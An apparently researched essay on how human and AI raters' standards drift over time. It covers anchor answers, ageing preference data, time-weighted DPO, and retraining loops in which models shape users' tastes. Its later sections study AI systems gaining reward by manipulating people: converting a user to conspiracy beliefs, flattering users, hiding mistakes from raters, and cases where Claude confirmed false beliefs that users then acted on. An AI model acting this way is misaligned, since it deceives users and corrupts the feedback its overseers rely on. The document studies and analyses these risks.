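Li's method uses a series of imaginary bets to detect a change in the judge. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets that each new score will be unusually high or low. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often someone checks. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the judge has changed. Li sets the alarm higher than this because the monitor tracks several kinds of score at once. When Li replaced the judge with a different version of Gemini, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. It should work for human raters too, but they would notice if they had to score the same anchor hundreds of times.

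### Anchors that people remember

A rater who recognizes an anchor may repeat the old rating, which would hide any drift in their standards. The rating could also change when the standard hasn't, because familiarity has made the answer more likeable, as in Zajonc's experiments, or because the rater has since learned that it contains a mistake. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that familiarity had affected their scientists' second ratings.

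One solution is to divide both the anchors and the raters randomly into two halves.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the raters | Anchor set 1 | Anchor set 2 |
| Second half of the raters | Anchor set 2 | Anchor set 1 |

The same people judge both sets of answers in each month, but nobody sees the same answer twice. If acceptance of both sets falls by about the same amount, neither memory nor a change in the rater mix can explain it, but practice at the task still could. To check, the company could recruit everyone in January but randomly choose some people to start rating only in June. If these late starters were as harsh in June as the returning raters, practice would not be the cause.

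### Anchors that grow old

An answer saved in 2024 may name an office-holder who has since left or recommend software that no longer exists. Raters who now give it a lower score are applying the same standard to an answer that has become wrong. Anchors should therefore concern questions whose answers don't go out of date, such as how to simplify a fraction or soften a blunt email, and someone should check the facts before each round.

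Raters can also recognize an old model's answers by their style and might mark them down for that reason alone, especially if they know the company is testing a new model. The lower ratings could reflect a real change in taste, but they would make the correction too large for a new model that writes differently.

A company will eventually have to replace its anchors. To put the old and new sets on the same scale, it can have raters judge both together for one period. Each replacement adds some error. If each one adds an error of about 2 points, four in a row would produce a combined error of about 4, assuming the errors are independent.

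### Drift that differs by feature

Correcting every score by the same amount assumes that drift affects all answers equally. Suppose raters tire of long answers, so that acceptance falls by 10 points for long anchors and 2 points for short ones. If half the anchors are long and half are short, the average fall is 6 points. The correction would then add 6 points to the score of a new model that writes short answers, when it should add only 2.

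Zhang and Esposito describe a similar problem with individual reviewers, who can be strict about one kind of fault and lenient about another. If a company subtracts a single figure for severity, it could still choose the wrong fault to repair. It could instead estimate drift separately for each feature, but each estimate needs its own large sample of ratings. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the weight scientists gave to originality, clarity and other qualities, although three weeks may be too short for such a change to appear.

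When raters choose the better of two answers, a change in their threshold for an acceptable answer doesn't affect the result, but a change in their preferences does. Having raters judge the same saved pairs in different periods can reveal a change in preferences if the answers in each pair differ mainly in one feature, such as length, and contain the same facts. Raters would choose the better answer and also say whether each one was acceptable, as Chen and colleagues recommend for every comparison. If the longer answers' share of the votes fell from 60% to 55% while acceptance stayed the same, raters' preferences would have changed without a general rise in standards. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 1,530 independent votes in each period, and every other feature would need its own set of pairs.

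## Do old preference data go out of date?

Preference data can become much less useful within months. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta reports that a reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the human choices in that month's batch. It matched only 56–58% in batches from the next three months, when guessing would match 50%. The questions and answers had also changed, which probably explains more of the drop than any change in the raters.

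A preference dataset can age in three ways:

- Old answers: the answers come from weaker models than the one a developer now wants to train.
- Old questions: the questions no longer match what people ask.
- Old labels: the recorded choices and scores reflect a standard that people no longer apply.

Outdated labels are harder to spot than outdated answers or questions. A developer can compare old answers with a current model's and count how many questions are in Russian or about programming. But a thumbs-up from 2023 looks the same as one from 2026, and the developer can only find out whether people would still give it by asking them to judge the same answer again.

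### Mixing labels from two years

Absolute labels go out of date when people's acceptance threshold moves. Suppose a company asks people in 2024 and 2026 whether answers are acceptable. An old model's answers have a quality of 6 and a new model's have a quality of 7, but the quality that raters perceive is normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 1. Between the two years, the threshold rises from 6 to 7.

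| | Old model's answers | New model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in 2024 | 50% | 84% |
| Accepted in 2026 | 16% | 50% |
| Average of both years | 33% | 67% |

If people judge both models' answers in both years, the combined labels still favour the new model, although the acceptance rates match neither year. But companies usually collect ratings of their current model, so the 2024 labels would cover only the old model and the 2026 labels only the new one. Both models would have an acceptance rate of 50%, and a reward model trained on all the labels would learn that the new answers are no better. If the threshold had risen to 7.5, people would have accepted only 31% of the new answers, and the reward model would learn to prefer the old ones.

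Pairwise labels avoid this problem because each rater judges both answers at the same time. In this example, about 76% of raters would choose the new model's answer in either year. Pairwise labels can still go out of date if people's tastes change. The tenant who preferred answer A in January might prefer the more detailed answer B in June. A reward model trained equally on both choices would predict an even split, even though the tenant preferred one answer each time.

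Thresholds can also fall. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Old labels from such a site would be too strict for today's users.

### Fresh comparisons for each new model

Developers have long known that reward models are less accurate on answers unlike those they were trained on. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of models, describes collecting more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches. Each round of training changed the assistant's answers, so before the next round Meta collected new comparisons of answers from the latest versions to keep the reward model accurate.

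The same problem can arise without any delay. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on answers from several other companies' models. It agreed with human raters only 56% of the time on answers from the model the developers wanted to improve.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for this. A reward model gives each answer a single number, which can't represent some patterns of preferences, such as circular ones. The best-fitting numbers therefore depend on which answers people compared. A model that takes both answers as input avoids this in theory, but with limited data it can still do worse on unfamiliar answers.

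Meta's later chatbot provides the most direct test of old reward models on new human labels. Each reward model in the table learned from all the comparisons collected up to the month shown. For each comparison, a rater read a saved conversation and chose the more engaging of two final replies.

| Newest training data | Agreement with September choices | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
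| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

When raters chatted with the model themselves, the September reward model's agreement fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, which is little better than guessing.

Each reward model reached 72–74% accuracy on the newest batch once its training included that batch, so the later batches were not simply harder to predict. The December reward model also predicted September's choices at least as well as the September model did, which suggests that the labels from different months did not conflict. If raters had reversed many of their preferences, training on the new choices should have made the model worse at predicting the old ones. Meta credits this consistency to keeping the raters' instructions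 nearly the same.

This evidence is limited because the reward model might have recognized each month's answers by their style and learned a separate standard for each. Three months is also a short time, and choices between two replies would not show whether raters had raised their threshold for an acceptable answer. Meta could have tested directly whether the old labels were out of date by asking its December raters to judge September's pairs again.

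### Questions that people no longer ask

The prompts in Chatbot Arena have changed considerably. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Mathematics, programming and longer conversations also became more common. Comparisons involving models that Arena has since retired therefore reflect an older mix of prompts.

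The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task to show how this can distort a ranking. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind of task but only a 20% chance on the second. B therefore wins 76% of its battles against D if 80% of questions are of the first kind, but only 34% if 20% are.

In the simulation, most questions in the first 1,000 battles came from the first task, and most in the next 1,000 came from the second. When the researchers removed D halfway through, the final ranking placed B and C higher, and A and D lower, than when all four models kept competing. The researchers chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that old comparisons can mislead but doesn't measure how much they distort Arena's actual ranking. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models without officially retiring them, so many real models, like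 D, have largely stopped competing.

To test the effect of training on old prompts, Meta trained two copies of the same chatbot, one with prompts from users of the latest version and the other with prompts from users of earlier versions, and randomly assigned users to one of them. Among people who used the chatbot at all, those with the copy trained on recent prompts engaged with it 10.6% more. But each prompt included the earlier part of a conversation, so the newer chatbot replies in the recent prompts may have contributed to the gain. More engagement also doesn't necessarily mean that people were more satisfied.

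### The age of public datasets

Much of the public preference data is several years old. The preference datasets Meta listed for Llama 2 included OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, published in 2020, and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, published in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Researchers still use some of this data. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) used questions and answers from Anthropic's dataset and from UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023. A 2026 study by Chen and colleagues relies on Arena votes collected up to August 2024.

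Whether the age of preference data matters depends on how the data are used. Chen and colleagues needed old votes to study change, and Son and colleagues replaced the original labels with new ones. An assistant trained on Anthropic's original labels would learn from the preferences of people who had never used ChatGPT. Companies rarely say which public datasets they still train on, so it is hard to know how common this is.

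### Criteria that change during grading

A person's standard can change in less than an hour because of the grading itself. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine people experienced in building products on language models grade a model's work. Most graded a task in which the model had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. In sessions of up to 40 minutes, the participants gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and wrote criteria for automatic checks.

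Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes listed "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and was no longer sure what the rule against hashtags meant. One other participant decided it meant leaving Nike out, while another decided it meant including Nike without the symbol.

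A rubric written before grading can therefore be out of date by the end of the session. The labels can also fail to reflect changes in graders' standards. Some participants went back and corrected earlier grades, but to stay consistent, one twice gave a bad grade to an answer they did not consider bad.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, since participants were adapting them to the answers they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme after discovering common errors. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) studied twelve practitioners who used AI to score records such as essays and job applications. These practitioners also worked out many of their criteria only while looking at the results.

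A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), raised the question of whether such changes reflect a better understanding of the task or just the particular answers people have seen. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used similar services wrote criteria for three tasks, then read three AI answers to each task and revised their criteria.

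The dietitians wrote no criteria about clear wording before they saw the AI answers, but an average of 4.2 afterwards. One of them added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it, and asked for bulleted lists of foods after seeing clearly formatted answers. Five AI models given the same assignment also began to base their criteria on what the answers contained. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and does badly on other data.

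So seeing formatted answers may have made people want formatting within minutes. But the study had no group that revised its criteria without reading answers, so some people might have added the same points after thinking for longer. To test whether people came to understand the task better or just fitted their criteria to the answers they saw, researchers could have them apply their original and revised criteria to answers from a different model. If people understood the task better, their revised criteria should still distinguish good answers from bad ones.

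### Giving old comparisons less weight

Instead of throwing old comparisons away, a developer can reduce their influence. Son and colleagues do this with a variation on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each pair, it calculates

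*m* = τ × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

Loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−*m*)))

Here π is the probability the assistant assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability the reference model assigns to it, and τ controls how closely the assistant stays to the reference model. The margin *m* plays the same role as the gap in strength in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the assistant to reduce the loss, which falls from 0.69 when *m* is 0 to 0.13 when *m* is 2.

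Ordinary DPO counts every pair equally, so it treats a change in people's preferences as random noise. Non-stationary DPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

Weighted loss = γ^age × loss

Age is the number of time steps since the newest comparisons, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Son and colleagues used 0.95 in several of their experiments. If each step were a month, the weights would be:

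| Age of the comparison | Weight if γ = 0.95 | Weight if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 2 years | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 4 years | 0.09 | 0.01 |

To test the method, Son and colleagues created the drift themselves. They randomly assigned 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback to 100 time steps, then used one existing reward model to label the preferred answers up to a certain step and a different one after it. Because the assignment was random, only the labels changed with time. They then checked whether a Llama 2 model trained on these pairs had learned the second reward model's preferences.

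The weighted method was up to 20% more accurate than ordinary DPO when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, the methods performed about equally well. Weighting also helped when preferences changed gradually. In another test, the researchers blended survey opinions from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.

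These experiments show that the method can work, but not that real preferences drift this way. A switch that reverses more than 70% of choices is far larger than anything observed on Arena, where the stronger model's share of wins held steady during 2024. For some tests, Son and colleagues also set γ with a formula that used the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know.

### When old labels are worth keeping

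Discarding old labels removes outdated preferences but leaves less data. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people now choose the longer of two answers and has 400 new votes and 1,600 old ones. If the true share today is 60%, an estimate from the new votes alone will have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Using all 2,000 votes reduces this to 1.1 points, but any change in taste since the old votes were collected will bias the estimate.

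The two approaches are about equally accurate if the share has changed by 2.7 points. If it has changed less, discarding the old votes makes the estimate less accurate. With ten times as many votes of each kind, the break-even point falls to 0.9 points, because an estimate from the new votes alone then has less random error.

Reducing the weight of old data has a similar drawback. With γ at 0.95, a hundred equal batches provide as much information as about 39 equally weighted ones. If preferences haven't changed, the random error is about 1.6 times as large as it would be without the weights. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in a test without drift, perhaps because they had enough data. In a simpler simulation, they found that dropping all comparisons older than a cutoff reached similar accuracy to weighting but needed more training, since old comparisons still contained useful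 information.

Old data can also preserve abilities that recent data don't cover well. For a time, Meta trained each version of Llama 2 only on the best answers from the version before, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta largely solved such problems by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. It also kept older public comparisons in its reward models' training data because it had seen no harm from them.

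A developer should therefore be most reluctant to discard labels on rare subjects and on matters where standards hardly change, such as whether a sum is correct. It should be more suspicious of thumbs-up ratings and judgments of tone. Age alone doesn't show which labels are out of date, so before removing or down-weighting a large dataset, the developer could have current raters re-rate a sample of it, much as they would with anchors.

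The choice also depends on which standard the assistant should meet. Chen and colleagues note that mixing labels from different periods may help a developer follow what users now want but adds noise if the goal is a fixed standard. An assistant trained only on the latest labels will follow current tastes, including any that earlier assistants helped to create.

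## What happens when a model is trained on standards it has helped to change?

If using an AI model changes people's standards, and a developer trains the next model on the same people's ratings, each model helps set the standard for its successor. Two simple calculations illustrate where this loop could lead, one with rising expectations and the other with a changing taste for a feature such as warmth. The numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted either calculation to data.

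### Expectations that follow quality

Suppose the quality of AI answers rises by *g* each period, while people's standard closes a fraction *a* of the distance between itself and current quality. This is the rule that Ganuthula and colleagues proposed for the hedonic treadmill, with steady progress added. If satisfaction depends on the gap between quality and the standard, then

New gap = (1 − *a*) × old gap + *g*

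The gap stops changing when it reaches *g*/*a*. With *a* = 0.25 and *g* = 1, that is 4 points. The standard then rises by a quarter of the gap each period, which is one point, the same as quality. At that point, steady progress keeps people as satisfied as they were but doesn't make them more satisfied. In the table, progress stops after period 3.

| Period | Quality of the newest model | Standard | Gap | Gap for a model frozen at 10 |
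|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 9.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 12 | 10.31 | 1.69 | −0.31 |

Once progress stops, satisfaction with the newest model falls by a quarter each period, even though the model has not gotten worse. Satisfaction with the frozen model falls from the start.

Arena's votes from 2023 and 2024 look much like the first three rows. Voters rejected unchanged models increasingly often, while the overall share of "both are bad" votes stayed near a fifth. Chen and colleagues compare this pattern to a treadmill. Later votes fit less well, because the share among the top 25 models roughly halved after reasoning models arrived. In this calculation, that would require faster progress or slower adaptation. Chen and colleagues leave open whether standards would level off if progress slowed. Votes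 on unchanged models could help answer that, because rejections should rise more slowly if standards are leveling off.

In the same calculation, a one-point improvement adds 1 point of satisfaction in its first period, 0.75 in the next, and so on, for a total of 4. Four such improvements add 16 points in total whether a company releases them together or one at a time, though spacing them out avoids a slump.

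### A taste that follows the model

Now suppose people start with a taste of 1 for warmth, and using a model adds *b* times that model's warmth. The developer then retrains the model so that its warmth matches the new taste. This gives

New taste = 1 + *b* × old taste

The number *b* is the strength of the loop. It is positive if people come to want more of what they get, and negative if they tire of it. When *b* is between −1 and 1, taste settles at 1/(1 − *b*).

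| Loop strength | Starting taste | After one retraining | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | about 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.13 | grows without limit |

At a strength of 0.5, the loop doubles the original taste. The developer would see no sign of trouble, because the model would match its users' wishes exactly. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced a general theory of models that alter their own data, calls such a model stable because it fits the data it produces, so retraining doesn't change it. A stable model may not be the best available, even by the developer's own measure, and it may not leave users better off.

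*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives the same equation for models that predict people's behavior. For example, a video platform may predict how long visitors will watch each video and display those with long predicted watch times more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers crowd onto the recommended route and slow it down.

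Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can stabilize a strong loop. The equivalent here is supplying only part of the warmth people want. If *b* is 1.5 and the developer supplies half, the model's warmth settles at 2 instead of growing forever. But people would want 4, so they would always find the model too cold.

Hardt concludes that suitably controlled retraining will eventually rank the options as people's original preferences did, even if the model's influence is much stronger than those preferences. This assumes that the loop is equally strong for every option. Suppose people start with a taste of 1.5 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and the loop has a strength of 0 for accuracy and 0.5 for warmth. The taste for accuracy stays at 1.5 while the taste for warmth rises to 2, so warmth now ranks above accuracy.

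### Evidence about the loop

Several findings bear on whether the feedback loop is positive or negative, but nobody has measured its strength. For warmth, the direction may depend on what the developer measures. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated warm models as less engaging over time but grew sadder about losing them. Training on engagement ratings would therefore push the next model towards less warmth, while training on return visits might push it towards more.

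The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues points to a positive feedback loop for agreement, since people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic model, though their mood didn't improve. Chatbot Arena voters' preferences about length hardly changed in eight months, which suggests a weak loop or none in that group.

Models have meanwhile become warmer. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for behaviour that seeks a relationship with the user, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. A positive feedback loop could explain this rise, but developers could also have become better at satisfying users whose tastes stayed the same.

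*LLMs as Oracles* proposes a similar loop for personal advice, in which answers that tell people what to do may lead them to ask for more decisions, and good ratings for these conversations feed into training. In data from the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic model asked for this kind of judgment or decision, compared with 4.4% for the balanced model and 5.5% for the model that challenged users. Flattery therefore can't be the whole explanation.

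There is better evidence that ratings can reward this kind of advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

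Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models, the users or the people who chose to leave ratings had changed.

Recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for people and learn from their clicks, have a longer history. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which such systems made people's choices more alike without making people more satisfied. Choices could become more alike without any change in taste if the systems offered less variety. The paper also cites an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Heavy use is therefore a poor guide to whether a product is good for people. But the experiment removed all of Facebook, so it can't isolate the effect of recommendations,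 let alone of retraining.

In principle, a developer could estimate the loop's strength from three successive versions of a model by dividing the second rise in taste by the first. In the first row of the taste table, taste rises by 0.5 and then by 0.25, so the estimate is 0.5. Hardt warns that this method fails if anything else changes between versions, as usually happens with commercial models.

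### Rewarding a system for changing people

Lambert observes that people's preferences keep changing with experience, while a reward model reduces them to a single score. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should maximize when its own actions can change how people judge it.

They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step. In each state of the world, the system takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects their judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

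- the possible states of the world, *s*
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ
- the actions available to the system, *a*
- the probability of each new *s* and θ, given the current *s*, θ and *a*
- a reward function for each θ, which scores every step as the person would in that cognitive state

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. A policy influences the person if it makes θ develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the person.

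In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, which would turn him into a believer. Bob scores this action at −100 before he believes and at +100 afterwards. If each step counts as Bob judges it at the time, the total after *n* steps is

−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1)

From the third step onwards, the system scores higher by converting Bob, and so changing what he wants, than by leaving him alone. After ten steps, the total is 800. If only Bob's final judgment counts, one step is enough, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion.

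Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Judgment that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
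| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave little for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at this step, ignoring the future | Makes the system less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
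| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) allows a policy only if every possible reward function scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between limiting a system to assistance that nobody could object to, which may be very little, and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, at the risk of being wrong.

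Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't remove the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead may favour clickbait, which gets clicks today but reduces users' trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But a system that plans further ahead has time to change users' standards and benefit from the change.

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. The comparison is loose, because an answer that hides its mistakes can fool a rater without changing what the rater wants. The theory treats both fooling raters and changing what they want as influence, since θ includes beliefs as well as preferences, but better fact-checking would solve only the first problem.

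### Which standard should a developer serve?

One option is to serve the user's earlier standard, which is already fixed, so the system gains nothing by changing the user's judgment. People sometimes ask to be held to an earlier standard. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order some.

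The best objection to relying on people's earlier standards is that people also change their minds for good reasons, and an assistant that kept to their old views would resist those changes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The earlier standard may also be the result of influence. If a user already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer first asks what he wants, he will request more of them, and asking again later may not help.

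Training a model to meet users' current standards respects their right to decide for themselves and keeps up with their needs. The objection is that a developer can then succeed by making users easier to please, without this showing in their ratings. This matters because users have given thumbs-up ratings to risky Claude conversations, though Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may really want to hand over their decisions.

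Kanwal and Tran favour a standard that people would endorse on reflection. They propose that a system's conduct is acceptable only if the person, looking back at the end, would not be too dissatisfied with how things went. They would also limit how far a system may change people or set their short-term wants against their long-term values.

Reflection seems to change people's answers. In *LLMs as Oracles*, 198 people compared answers that gave a verdict on a personal question with answers that left more of the judgment to the user. They chose the less directive answer 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% when asked which would help users develop their own interpretation. In another part of the research, 52 people saw an analysis of their own chat histories. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to, and 19 planned to rely on it less for judgments and decisions.

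These results don't show that the reflective answers are truer. The question about interpretation named a goal that favours less directive answers, and even then the 53% did not differ significantly from an even split. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewording the question alone shifted people's stated preferences towards whichever formula the researchers had chosen.

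A deeper objection is that the system may also have influenced the person who reflects. Kanwal and Tran judge a system's conduct from the person's final state, but the converted Bob also gives his approval from that state. Sharma and colleagues found real cases in which users acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users expressed continued belief, not regret, but users who had sent personal messages that Claude drafted often regretted it. Regret can therefore expose some harms, but only those that people recognize.

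ParetoUD avoids choosing among these standards, but Kanwal and Tran reject it because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their own proposal requires someone to set limits on how much regret and inner conflict to allow, and they have not tested it on users.

### Expecting accuracy and wanting flattery

Using an assistant can change a person's taste by teaching them to insist on real references or to crave praise. Both changes give a positive *b* in the taste equation. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can seem desirable when the same numbers come with a different story. If the system gave Bob lessons in checking sources, which he hated at first and later valued, it would look like a good teacher.

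The difference is how the taste arose and whether the user would keep it after learning the facts. A user who has caught an assistant inventing references has learned something true, and has no reason to drop the new standard after learning how it arose. A taste for flattery may depend on a mistake, such as believing that the assistant praises only good ideas. Under Sharma and colleagues' criteria, which support this distinction, an interaction harms people if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values.

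Researchers could test whether an assistant's regular users prefer flattery partly because they don't know how often it praises bad ideas. They could tell a random half of these users how often it does, then have all of them choose between flattering and candid answers to new questions. If the informed users chose flattery less often than the others, that lack of knowledge would explain part of the preference.

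Some people would probably still choose flattery, and they are entitled to, but their choice can affect others. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the neutral model rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the AI on how well they felt understood. Among users of the sycophantic model, the gap was 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the sycophantic group's lower satisfaction with their social lives, although such an analysis can't prove causation.

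A developer could let users' demands for accuracy keep rising while limiting how far praise can raise an answer's score. Users who knowingly want more praise would then get less than they asked for, and the developer would have to justify that choice to them.
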